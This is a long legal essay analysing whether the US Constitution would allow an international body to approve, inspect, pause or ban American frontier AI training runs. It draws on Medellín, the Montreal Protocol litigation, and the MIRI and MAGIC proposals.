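# Can the United States Let an International Body Control American AI Development? Appointments, Nondelegation and the Constitution

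## What does it mean to delegate US authority to an international body, and which constitutional rules apply?

International delegation occurs when the United States grants an international body authority to make decisions or take actions. The body may be an organisation, a council, an inspectorate or a tribunal, so long as states created it by agreement and the US government does not control it alone. The United States has granted such authority over chemical weapons, import duties and farm pesticides, and constitutional lawyers have disputed all three grants. Some proposals for governing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would extend this authority to decisions about which models American companies may train.

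Suppose an American company plans a very large AI training run. Congress has passed no rule against it, but the United States has joined an agreement under which an international body approves or refuses any run above a training-compute threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used in training. If the body refuses the company's application, whose law has stopped the run?

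If the agreement contains only promises between governments, the body's refusal to allow a training run may not legally bind the company. The refusal obliges the United States, as a country, to prevent the run, but the company could still start training, and the US government would have to answer to its partners. If Congress, when it approved the agreement, also made it an offence to train above the threshold without the body's consent, federal prosecutors could enforce the refusal and seek fines. US law would then prohibit the run, even though no member of Congress voted on it and no American official decided it. Nearly all the constitutional difficulty arises in this second case.

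### Binding the United States and binding a company

The leading case on the difference between an international obligation and binding domestic law is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, had ruled that the United States violated a treaty on consular access and owed 51 named Mexican nationals a fresh review of their convictions and sentences. One of them, José Ernesto Medellín, was on death row in Texas and asked the state's courts to apply the ruling. The Supreme Court accepted that the ruling created an obligation for the United States under international law. But it held that the ruling did not bind Texas courts, because none of the treaties involved made ICJ judgments federal law and Congress had passed no statute that did. The majority added that Congress, not the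 President, is responsible for turning such an obligation into federal law.

A decision is domestically binding if courts will enforce it as law inside the United States. McGinnis (2009) argues in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation* that only delegations of power to make such decisions raise serious questions of legality under US law. When a decision binds the country only towards other states, Congress or the President must still use domestic powers to give it effect at home, and voters can hold them responsible for the change. Edward Swaine, another law professor, had questioned whether the distinction matters so much, since an international duty affects how the United States behaves even if courts won't enforce it. McGinnis replies that many foreign acts affect the United States without having any status in its law.

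Swaine's point has some practical force in the training case. An administration facing a breach of its promises would pressure the company, and the company might give way. But a company that refused would have broken no law, and officials who wanted to stop it would have to find authority in US law. An arrangement that binds only the government is therefore easy to justify constitutionally, but it leaves a determined developer free to proceed until American officials act.

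### The constitutional texts

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress "All legislative Powers herein granted." Courts derive the nondelegation doctrine from this clause, which means Congress may not transfer its legislative power to someone else. Congress may let an agency make rules under a statute if it supplies an intelligible principle, meaning guidance for the agency to follow. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, an annotation of the clause, gives two reasons for requiring this guidance: elected representatives should make the basic policy choices, and judges need a standard for judging the agency's conduct.

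Article I also sets out how a bill becomes law. As the Federalist Society's *Revitalizing the Nondelegation Doctrine* summarizes it, both chambers must agree to pass the bill and then either persuade the President to sign it or override a veto. Lawyers call these steps bicameralism and presentment. They slow legislation and prevent any one institution from making law alone. An international council's resolution goes through neither step, so it can bind a company only if a statute or treaty adopted through the constitutional process gives it legal force.

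The Treaty Clause of Article II allows the President to make treaties only if two thirds of the senators present agree, so a President cannot commit the country by treaty without wide support.

The Appointments Clause, also in Article II, governs how officers of the United States are appointed. An officer is someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under US law. The President nominates officers and the Senate confirms them. For inferior officers, who work under a superior's direction, Congress may instead let the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments make the appointment. *The Appointments Clause* (2026), from Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, describes the clause as intended partly to stop Congress from encroaching on the other branches and partly to make the President and Senate answerable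 for bad choices.

Article II also vests the executive power in the President. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court gave that provision more force by holding 6–3 that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports the majority's view that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. On this reading, the Constitution gives the President the executive power so that a single elected person answers for everyone who enforces federal law. Refusing an American company permission to train a model looks like that kind of enforcement if a statute makes the refusal binding.

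Article III gives the judicial power of the United States to federal courts whose judges have life tenure and whose pay Congress may not cut. These protections are meant to let judges rule against the government or a popular cause without fearing for their jobs.

### How the United States joins an agreement and puts it into effect

A President can bring the United States into an AI agreement mainly by treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote of the Senate, or by congressional-executive agreement, which needs an ordinary majority in each house. Congress may authorise a congressional-executive agreement in advance or approve it after signature. Presidents also conclude some agreements on their own constitutional authority, but these are a small minority.

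Treaties are better known than executive agreements but much rarer. Justia's *International Agreements Without Senate Approval* counts 759 treaties between 1940 and 1989 and 13,016 published executive agreements, most of which rested at least partly on a statute. Congress used legislation to authorise membership of the International Labor Organization in 1934 and to approve the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), while the Chemical Weapons Convention went to the Senate as a treaty. According to Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023), no court has held that the two forms are fully interchangeable or set out which subjects require a treaty.

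Joining a treaty does not necessarily make its terms enforceable in American courts. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause lists treaties as part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but for nearly two centuries courts have distinguished between provisions that are self-executing and those that are not. Courts apply a self-executing provision as domestic law without an implementing statute. Other provisions bind the United States internationally, but courts cannot enforce them without such a statute. To decide whether a provision is self-executing, judges read the text for signs of what the President and Senate intended, and they respect any declaration that the Senate attached to its consent. Mulligan adds that lower courts have treated some subjects as outside the reach of self-executing treaties, including spending federal money and, in some opinions, creating criminal liability. An AI treaty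 that threatened executives with prison would very probably need a statute, whatever its text.

An implementing statute is an ordinary act of Congress that turns an international promise into domestic law. It typically defines the forbidden conduct, puts an agency in charge and sets the penalty. In 1916, for example, the United States and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to protect birds that migrated across the border. Congress implemented the agreement with the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Anyone prosecuted for shooting a protected bird was charged under an American statute, and the members of Congress who voted for it could know what they were forbidding. A statute against training any model that an international body may later disapprove is different, because Congress sets the penalty before anyone has decided which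 models are prohibited.

Congress can also use the statute to put American institutions between the body and the citizen. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit private sites, which raised worries about searches. Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, points out that Congress required a warrant from a US judicial official for every inspection of private premises without the owner's consent. She thinks this solved the problem, and reports more generally that constitutional objections to delegations usually fade once one reads the agreement together with its surrounding legislation.

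Congress can later pass a statute that overrides the agreement in domestic law, though the United States would then be in breach of its obligations to the other parties, as the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains. Because of that consequence, American courts hesitate to conclude that Congress intended to override the agreement, and they try to read the two texts as consistent.

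### Three objections under one name

Critics of an arrangement like the one in the training case tend to call it an unconstitutional delegation without elaborating. The phrase covers three complaints, which rest on different parts of the Constitution and require different remedies. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned Note in the Harvard Law Review, lists them separately but addresses only the complaint about lawmaking.

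The nondelegation complaint is that Congress gave away its power to make law. If a statute forbids any training run the international body considers unsafe, the body decides what the law forbids. The nearest precedent concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide for strawberries and tomatoes. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, phased out the chemical and let the member states jointly decide on exemptions. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to treat one of those joint decisions as US law. It read the implementing statute narrowly because giving the decision legal force would have raised serious nondelegation questions.

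A different complaint is that the wrong people execute US law. Congress may have written every word of a rule, and written it clearly, but no American official appointed the person who applies it to an American. *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (Yoo 1998) argues that the Chemical Weapons Convention has this problem because its inspectors exercise authority over American citizens under federal law, yet nobody has appointed them as the Appointments Clause requires. Critics can also rely on *Slaughter* to object that the President cannot dismiss these inspectors.

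Another objection is that the wrong people would act as judges. Under NAFTA, panels drawn from two countries issued binding decisions on whether American companies could obtain extra duties against Canadian and Mexican rivals that exported goods below cost. McGinnis suggests that these panels may well have been unconstitutional because they decided rights under US law. He also objects more broadly to giving international rulings direct effect, because federal judges could not correct their legal errors and the people who made them would lack the tenure of American judges and would not be chosen through a similarly accountable process.

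Resolving one constitutional objection can leave the others in place. If Congress itself wrote a precise FLOP threshold into law, that would largely answer the objection that it had given up lawmaking power, but not the objection to a foreign inspector measuring FLOP in a Virginia data centre. If a Senate-confirmed American ran the inspections, the company might still be able to appeal only to a tribunal in The Hague. Courts do not always keep the doctrines separate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) observes that judges sometimes apply one framework instead of another, or both, depending on how the parties argue the case. The report is about a related rule, under which a private actor may help exercise federal power only if it is subordinate to a federal agency. An international body is neither a federal agency nor a private business, so lawyers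 have to argue about which it more resembles.

### Reasoning by analogy

Whether the Constitution allows this kind of international delegation is still debated because the Supreme Court has never ruled on it directly. In *Medellín*, the Court found no domestically binding delegation in the treaties, so it did not need to decide whether the Constitution would have allowed one. It did say that a promise to abide by an international adjudication can be a treaty obligation like any other if the agreement is consistent with the Constitution, but that condition does not settle what the Constitution allows.

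Delegation to an international AI body is easiest to defend if the body is treated like an ordinary federal agency. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* argues that courts should review international grants of rulemaking power no more strictly than domestic ones. Domestic review is lenient, and since 1935 the Supreme Court has not struck down any statute for granting an agency power too vaguely. McGinnis thinks the comparison makes international bodies look more accountable than they are. The President can appoint an agency's head and usually dismiss that person, and Congress can amend the agency's statute, but the United States can do little about an international body except persuade its partners or leave. He asks the reader to imagine that the President could not fire the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency but could cancel its entire governing statute, the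 Clean Air Act. Cancelling the whole act would be so damaging that the administrator could safely ignore the President.

In the *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013) on the international law blog Opinio Juris, a reviewer of Curtis Bradley's book on international law in the US legal system agrees with Bradley that international delegations face the same structural limits as domestic ones, and that treating agreements as not self-executing avoids most conflicts. They disagree about the International Criminal Court because they use different analogies. Bradley compares handing over a suspect to extradition to a foreign country, and concludes that the United States would delegate no power. The reviewer replies that the court would take the case only after finding the United States unwilling or unable to prosecute, and might then try an American for the same crimes that a US court could have tried.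 That looks to him like a transfer of America's own power to punish.

Comparing an international AI body to a domestic agency has also become less helpful to supporters of such a body since the Harvard Note appeared. The Note dealt with nondelegation, where the rules for agencies are lenient. On executive power, however, the President can generally dismiss the people who run an agency after *Slaughter*, although the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, citing its distinct history. Few governments would join a body whose members the American President could dismiss at will.

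## What powers would proposed AI bodies hold over American developers?

Proposals for international AI bodies include six powers over developers: setting or changing general rules, approving individual training runs, inspecting data centres, ordering a pause, deciding disputes, and holding the exclusive right to train frontier models. The constitutional objections don't apply equally to all six, because changing a rule looks most like lawmaking, approving a run or inspecting a site looks like executing the law, and deciding a dispute looks like judging.

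Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a fifteen-article agreement that includes most of these powers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers can develop it safely. They offer the text as an illustration, treat its numbers as guesses and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. But they wrote it out clause by clause, so a reader can check who would make each decision.

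### Who would run the MIRI agreement

Article III creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body, which does the day-to-day work. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term. The Council needs consensus for anything it initiates, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States could therefore block much of what a Director-General decided. Dismissing a Director-General would presumably need consensus too, so the United States could not do it unless China agreed.

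The draft agreement places its obligations on governments. Each party promises to ban certain AI training and to stop companies in its jurisdiction from doing it. Under Article IX, each party must also empower a domestic agency to punish restricted research, and pass any statutes needed to do so. The agreement would therefore affect American companies mainly through US law, and Congress would have to decide how far to make the body's decisions binding under that law.

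### Setting and changing the rules

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. A stricter limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The 10^24 ceiling was already below the frontier when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 in roughly a week.

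If the text stopped there, the agreement would delegate no rulemaking power, however severe the ban, because the negotiators would have chosen the 10^24 figure and members of the Senate or Congress would know it when they voted.

An agreement delegates power when it lets an international body later change a limit, apply it to particular cases or waive it. The MIRI draft allows all three. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may change the thresholds immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

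Suppose the Director-General lowered the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP on March 1. An American company halfway through an approved run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would exceed the new limit that day, and the draft has no exception for runs already under way. The change would take effect without the agreement of any American official. At the end of the month, the United States could lift the new limit by withholding its vote, but the text is unclear about whether it could act sooner. Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and does not exempt emergency changes, yet it also says those changes "remain in effect for thirty days." Scher and colleagues comment that the technical body's rapid decisions are subject to a veto, without explaining when a member may cast it.

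The Director-General's emergency power also covers the boundaries of restricted research. Article VIII restricts work that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. A division of the technical body decides which of this work is controlled and which is prohibited, and may modify the definitions. This is a wider power than moving a FLOP threshold. Because "significantly" is vague, an engineer would have to consult the division's decisions to learn what the ban covered.

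A developer would face a similar problem with the AI Technique Whitelist. Training above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on this list, which the technical body compiles and can revise. The parties would have chosen the initial thresholds themselves, but they would approve the agreement before the technical body had written the list.

Article XIV goes further and lets the Council amend the agreement itself. Amendments take effect once the Council's members agree, and the article does not require the parties to ratify them at home. The American representative would have to consent, so China could not impose an amendment on the United States. But that representative could help change an agreement that the Senate or Congress had approved, without seeking new approval from either.

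Scher and colleagues have a practical reason for leaving so much open. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling would produce a model that would have required about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The research restrictions are meant to slow this trend, but the draft does not rely on them to stop it. A ceiling that only a new treaty or statute could change might therefore soon permit the models that the parties had meant to prevent.

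### Approving individual training runs

For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, Article IV sets out a procedure much like the licensing arrangement in the hypothetical training case. Before the run starts, the government must report it to the technical body and provide all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. The technical body's staff examine the data under supervision, and the body may deny the run if they do not get enough access. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on the whitelist, and either side may withhold approval or demand changes.

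A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American company's training run in Texas. The US veto would probably not help, because it covers decisions by the technical body, and these inspectors represent their governments. The article also does not limit the grounds for refusal. Inspectors must check the techniques, but they need not approve a run that passes, give reasons or hear an appeal. This power gives a foreign official more direct control over an American developer than any other in the draft.

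The same power would let an American inspector stop a training run in Shanghai. Scher and colleagues assume that the American and Chinese governments do not trust each other and would each want to verify the other's compliance for itself. Replacing the Chinese inspector with an American one would make the arrangement easier to defend under the Constitution, but China would lose its direct check on American training.

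The technical body may also grant exceptions to the ban for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General deems safe, including runs above 10^24 FLOP. This power lets it choose which companies may do what the law forbids to everyone else.

The American veto is much less useful here, because it lets the United States block new restrictions but not lift existing ones. If the technical body approved an exception for an American medical company and China vetoed it, the ban would still apply to the company, and the US government could not exempt the company without breaching the agreement.

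### Inspecting sites and ordering pauses

Article X lets the Council order a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The Council must agree by consensus, so the United States could block any challenge inspection on its own territory. Once the Council approves an inspection, the host government must grant access within 24 hours, but the members of the inspection team need the host's approval. Each country can face at most twenty challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

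Routine monitoring under Article VII would intrude much more on American companies. It covers every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and the parties consent to it in advance. The technical body chooses the methods, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and devices that let the Council disable chips remotely. The technical body may also restrict how fast the chips run or how they communicate. If it concludes that it cannot verify what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, so in practice the verification article includes a power to shut down a data centre. Under Article V, a company would also need the technical body's approval before moving AI chips, even within the United States.

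Inspectors could question people as well as examine machines. Under Article IX, the United States and China could interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics, and auditors from both countries could be stationed inside high-risk organisations. A researcher's own government may supervise the interview.

The power to order pauses is more explicit. If monitoring of an approved run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body may pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The draft does not define "worrisome". Pausing a single run applies the agreement to particular facts, but pausing a class is closer to making a new general rule, because it would also stop companies whose own models had shown nothing alarming. The American veto should apply to both kinds of pause, since the technical body orders them.

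Other designs delegate less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a survey of existing proposals, recommends a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would face rigorous oversight rather than an automatic ban. The treaty would require audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI Safety Institutes, public bodies several governments have set up to test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

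This treaty would leave power over American companies with a US agency if the American institute audits them and decides whether to pause them, even with advice from foreign colleagues. If the network can overrule the American institute, the treaty would transfer that power to an international body, and the companies would be in much the same position as under the MIRI draft.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. Of the six powers, these methods mainly involve inspection. If an auditor can only report a violation, the company's own government still decides whether to stop it, though the audit may put that government under pressure. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026)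 argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If they are right, each government would have its own reasons to act on an auditor's report, and the international body would need fewer powers of command. Scher and colleagues are less willing to depend on those reasons, so their draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present before training begins.

### Deciding disputes

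Article XI of the MIRI draft creates a procedure for governments only. A party that suspects a violation notifies the other, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that fails, the complaining party may ask the Council to adjudicate. If the Council finds a violation, it may demand more monitoring, require a country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which under Article XII range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware.

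A company cannot bring a case under this procedure. If the Chinese inspector refused the company's application, it would have to persuade the US government to complain to the Council, which would consist of the United States and China. The draft does not disqualify a member from judging its own conduct. If the consensus rule applies to findings of violation, each country could block a finding against itself, and a dispute between them could end without a decision.

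Compared with the trade panels under NAFTA, the MIRI draft does little to replace American judges. It sets up no tribunal to rule on a company's rights, and it doesn't forbid the company from suing in a US court. But it does allow the Council to decide that the United States must surrender hardware, most of which would belong to private companies.

The United States could also withdraw under Article XV, on twelve months' notice, if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it would have to move its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the Council controls, or make them permanently inoperable. McGinnis complained that leaving an international body is often too drastic to keep its officials in check. Leaving this one would mean giving up most of the country's capacity to run AI, and other parties could still take protective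 actions against it afterwards. Overriding the agreement by statute would not release the United States from these obligations to the other parties.

### Holding the exclusive right to train

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that a single international institution should do all the world's advanced AI research. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a contested term for AI that can match or outperform humans at most valuable work. MAGIC would train models in a highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its members would prohibit everyone else from training models above a compute limit, and the proposal suggests 10^24 FLOP. Governments would enforce the limit by requiring cloud-computing providers to block larger training runs. Companies could still build narrow systems, for example to read medical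 images or detect fraud.

This proposal would restrict American frontier developers the most, because only the consortium could train such models and companies could not apply for permission. But the ban itself may delegate very little authority. If Congress prohibited private training above 10^24 FLOP, Congress would have made the rule, and American agencies could enforce it without consulting the consortium. The consortium would not exercise authority over an American company merely by training models in Singapore. A licensing body that approved nearly every application would restrict developers far less, but it would exercise authority over them by deciding each case.

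Delegation becomes an issue when the limit has to change. Hausenloy and colleagues expect more efficient algorithms to make powerful models cheaper to train, and they want MAGIC to lower the threshold over time in response. They leave open whether member states would have to approve each reduction. Congress would keep control of the rule if it had to pass a new statute each time. But if US law automatically adopted MAGIC's latest figure, MAGIC would decide which American companies had to stop, and it would have an interest in lowering the threshold because every reduction would extend its monopoly.

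One version of the MAGIC proposal sets two thresholds for training runs. Each country would monitor and audit runs on its territory that exceed the lower threshold and require developers to report them, while runs above the higher threshold would be illegal by default. Only American officials would therefore supervise runs in the United States that fall between the two, whereas the MIRI draft gives Chinese inspectors a say over mid-sized runs. MAGIC is more restrictive for companies at the frontier, but it could give foreign officials less authority over companies just below it.

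*Taking control* (2023) presents the same consortium as part of a wider plan against extinction risk and adds the task of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. That could mean only helping governments to detect violations. But if MAGIC's own staff could enter American data centres or order American cloud providers to cut off a customer, it would have the power to inspect companies and give them orders, as well as its monopoly.

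Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave the legislation to others, but they suggest that the United States and a few other countries first adopt national moratoria, which would later become the basis for a treaty. In that case, Congress would have enacted the American moratorium before MAGIC existed, and the treaty would need to transfer power only over later changes to the moratorium.

### Current US policy

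The Trump administration opposes giving an international body any of these powers. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration rejected efforts to build a global governance framework and urged countries to form partnerships among free-market economies. On September 22, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

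Trump also opposes the partnership with China on which the MIRI draft depends. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, that he "would rather not integrate" because the United States was ahead. On November 19, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A later administration could reverse these policy statements without changing any law.

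At home the administration has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* identifies it as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company agrees to maintain internal controls, work with an independent external auditor that assesses them, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. It gives no role to an international body and does not require government permission for a training run, though its text states that turning these steps into laws and regulations may make sense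 over time.

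## Would an international body's decisions automatically become US law?

If a later administration joined an agreement like the MIRI draft, American developers would need to know whether the international body's orders became US law as soon as it issued them. In the two leading cases on other international bodies, *Medellín* and a dispute over the pesticide methyl bromide, the courts held that the bodies' decisions did not automatically become US law. The courts therefore did not have to decide whether the Constitution would have allowed them to.

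### The consular case

When Texas police arrested José Ernesto Medellín for murder in 1993, they did not tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified, as the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires. He first raised this after his conviction, and the Texas courts ruled that he was too late. Mexico took the matter to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on behalf of Medellín and others. The ICJ's 2004 judgment, *Avena*, required the United States to review their convictions and sentences, even where a prisoner had raised the claim too late under state rules, but let it do so "by means of its own choosing".

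The U.S. Supreme Court had already interpreted the same convention differently in *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006), which involved prisoners whom *Avena* did not name. It held that states could apply their ordinary deadlines to consular claims. If *Avena* was federal law, Texas would have to follow an interpretation that the Supreme Court had rejected.

Medellín relied mainly on two treaties. The United States had joined the Optional Protocol to the Vienna Convention, and so had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about consular access. Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, a country that is party to an ICJ case "undertakes to comply" with the judgment. Medellín argued that because the Constitution makes treaties supreme law, the Texas courts had to comply too.

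Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, thought the Optional Protocol settled only where a dispute would be heard, not whether a country had to obey the ruling. The duty to obey came from the Charter, and Roberts read "undertakes to comply" as a promise that Congress and the President would take future action. The drafters had not written that a country "shall" or "must" comply, and they had not addressed judges.

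The rest of Article 94 supported this reading. If a country ignores an ICJ judgment, the other party may go to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The President and Senate knew about the veto when they accepted the Charter, so they had kept the option of not complying. Automatic enforcement by American judges would have taken that option away. Roberts added that nobody in the case could name a country whose courts treated ICJ judgments as binding domestic law. He was also troubled that if a judgment took effect automatically, neither Texas nor the Supreme Court could challenge the ICJ's reasoning.

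President George W. Bush had tried to supply the missing authority in a February 2005 memorandum, declaring that the United States would meet its obligation "by having State courts give effect to the decision." The majority accepted that his reasons were compelling but held that he lacked the power. The Senate consents to a non-self-executing treaty on the understanding that the treaty will have no domestic effect of its own. A President who unilaterally gives it domestic effect acts against the Senate's understanding, and presidential power is weakest in such conflicts. Presidents have long had the power to settle financial claims between Americans and foreign governments, but none had used it to make state courts reopen criminal convictions. Bush could still pursue compliance by other lawful means.

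Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but found the case closer than Roberts did. He contrasted the Charter with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which makes the decisions of its seabed disputes chamber enforceable in each member country like judgments of that country's highest court. He also urged Texas to grant the review voluntarily. Oklahoma had already done so for another prisoner named in *Avena*, and its governor had commuted the man's death sentence.

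Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, thought the majority was searching the treaties for words that negotiators had no reason to include. In Britain a treaty almost always needs an act of Parliament before it changes domestic law, while the Netherlands applies many treaties directly. Negotiators from countries with such different systems would rarely agree on a clause about domestic effect, so the absence of one "proves nothing at all". Breyer listed 29 cases in which the Supreme Court had held or assumed that treaty provisions were self-executing, and argued that few if any were clear on the point. He warned that about 70 other treaties sent disputes to the ICJ in similar terms.

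Breyer would have asked instead whether a provision concerns matters that judges usually handle, whether it creates specific individual rights, and whether direct enforcement would cause constitutional controversy. *Avena* fit these criteria well because it called for a hearing on whether a procedural mistake had harmed a defendant. An order to stop a training run would fit them much less well. Breyer listed judgments about military hostilities and the handling of nuclear material among those Congress would be unlikely to make automatically enforceable. An international AI body's orders could therefore lack automatic legal force even under the dissent's approach.

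The majority held only that these particular treaties did not make *Avena* enforceable, and that the President could not do so alone. It also remarked that Congress could give ICJ judgments "wholesale effect" by statute. As a similar example, it cited a federal statute on awards by tribunals that hear disputes between foreign investors and governments. American courts must enforce the financial part of those awards as if a state court had given final judgment. McGinnis observes that all the justices seem to have assumed Congress or the treaty-makers could give the ICJ binding authority in such a case. That assumption helps supporters of an international AI body, but the Court did not need it to decide the case, and paying an award is very different from obeying a regulator.

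### The methyl bromide case

The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) is closer to AI regulation, because it concerned limits that an international meeting had set on an industrial product. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the parties accepted as critical. The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 metric tons. In March 2004, after a deadlock, the parties allowed it 8,942 tons, of which 7,659 could be newly produced and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They had also agreed that a country should authorise new production only if its stocks could not meet the need and users had taken every feasible step to reduce that need.

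In December 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that allowed all 7,659 tons of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. It objected that EPA had not subtracted existing stocks from that amount, even though they seemed to be at least as large as the country's whole exemption. It also objected that EPA had let farmers without a critical need use those stocks.

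NRDC argued that the parties' decisions limit what EPA may do, because the Clean Air Act lets EPA grant exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol" and the Protocol leaves the exemptions to the parties.

The court first avoided the question by ruling that NRDC had not shown enough harm to sue. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the legal publisher ELR's summary of that ruling, calls the status of the parties' decisions a novel and difficult issue. Five months later the court decided that NRDC had shown enough harm, so it had to address that issue.

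If the decisions were law, Judge Raymond Randolph reasoned, either Congress had delegated lawmaking to an international body or it had let the parties amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. Either would raise serious constitutional questions. Courts prefer to read a statute to avoid such questions if the text allows it, and Randolph thought it "far more plausible" that the Act and the Protocol had created a continuing political commitment between governments. Under that reading, the United States might have to defend its exemptions at the parties' next meeting, but not in court.

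To illustrate, Randolph imagined a treaty with France and Germany to conserve fuel. If diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American drivers had to obey it. Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, objects that the comparison is unfair because the imaginary treaty did not mention speed limits, whereas the Protocol banned methyl bromide by name and expressly left the exemptions to the parties. This is a good objection to the illustration, but Randolph also argued that the Protocol contained no conditions for exemptions for the later decisions to interpret. The parties had made an "agreement to agree", which courts do not usually enforce even in an ordinary contract.

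The court held that the decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them. Randolph read the Act narrowly in part because of his doubts about delegation, but he did not rule that Congress could never make such decisions binding. He wrote that side agreements are not law "without congressional action", which implies that some congressional action might make them law.

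Judge Harry Edwards wrote separately to stress that the holding was "precise and limited." He rested it on the grounds that nothing in the Protocol suggested the decisions would bind domestic courts, and that the decisions filled gaps in the treaty instead of interpreting its words. He did not adopt Randolph's constitutional argument. He also left open whether a tribunal's judgment would bind the United States if the country had agreed in a treaty to abide by it. Two years later, the Supreme Court answered that question for ICJ judgments in *Medellín*, but it based its answer on the wording of particular treaties.

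### What Congress did adopt in advance

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can also make "adjustments", which change its timetables and limits without a formal amendment that each country must ratify. The 2005 deadline for methyl bromide was an adjustment. Congress treated adjustments differently from other decisions. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties thereto", so the Act's references to the Protocol include later adjustments that Congress has not voted on.

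NRDC and EPA agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not rule on whether this definition is constitutional. It mentioned the definition in two footnotes without questioning it. Cotter overlooks the difference between adjustments and exemptions when he cites the Protocol's statement that decisions to adjust "shall be binding on all Parties" as proof that the exemption decisions were binding.

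A court would find it much harder to avoid a dispute over an adjustment. John Knox, in a comment on Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA*, asks what would happen if someone sued EPA for ignoring an adjustment. The Protocol makes adjustments binding and the Clean Air Act includes them, so a judge could hardly call them mere political commitments. But on Randolph's reasoning, giving them legal force would raise the same constitutional problems.

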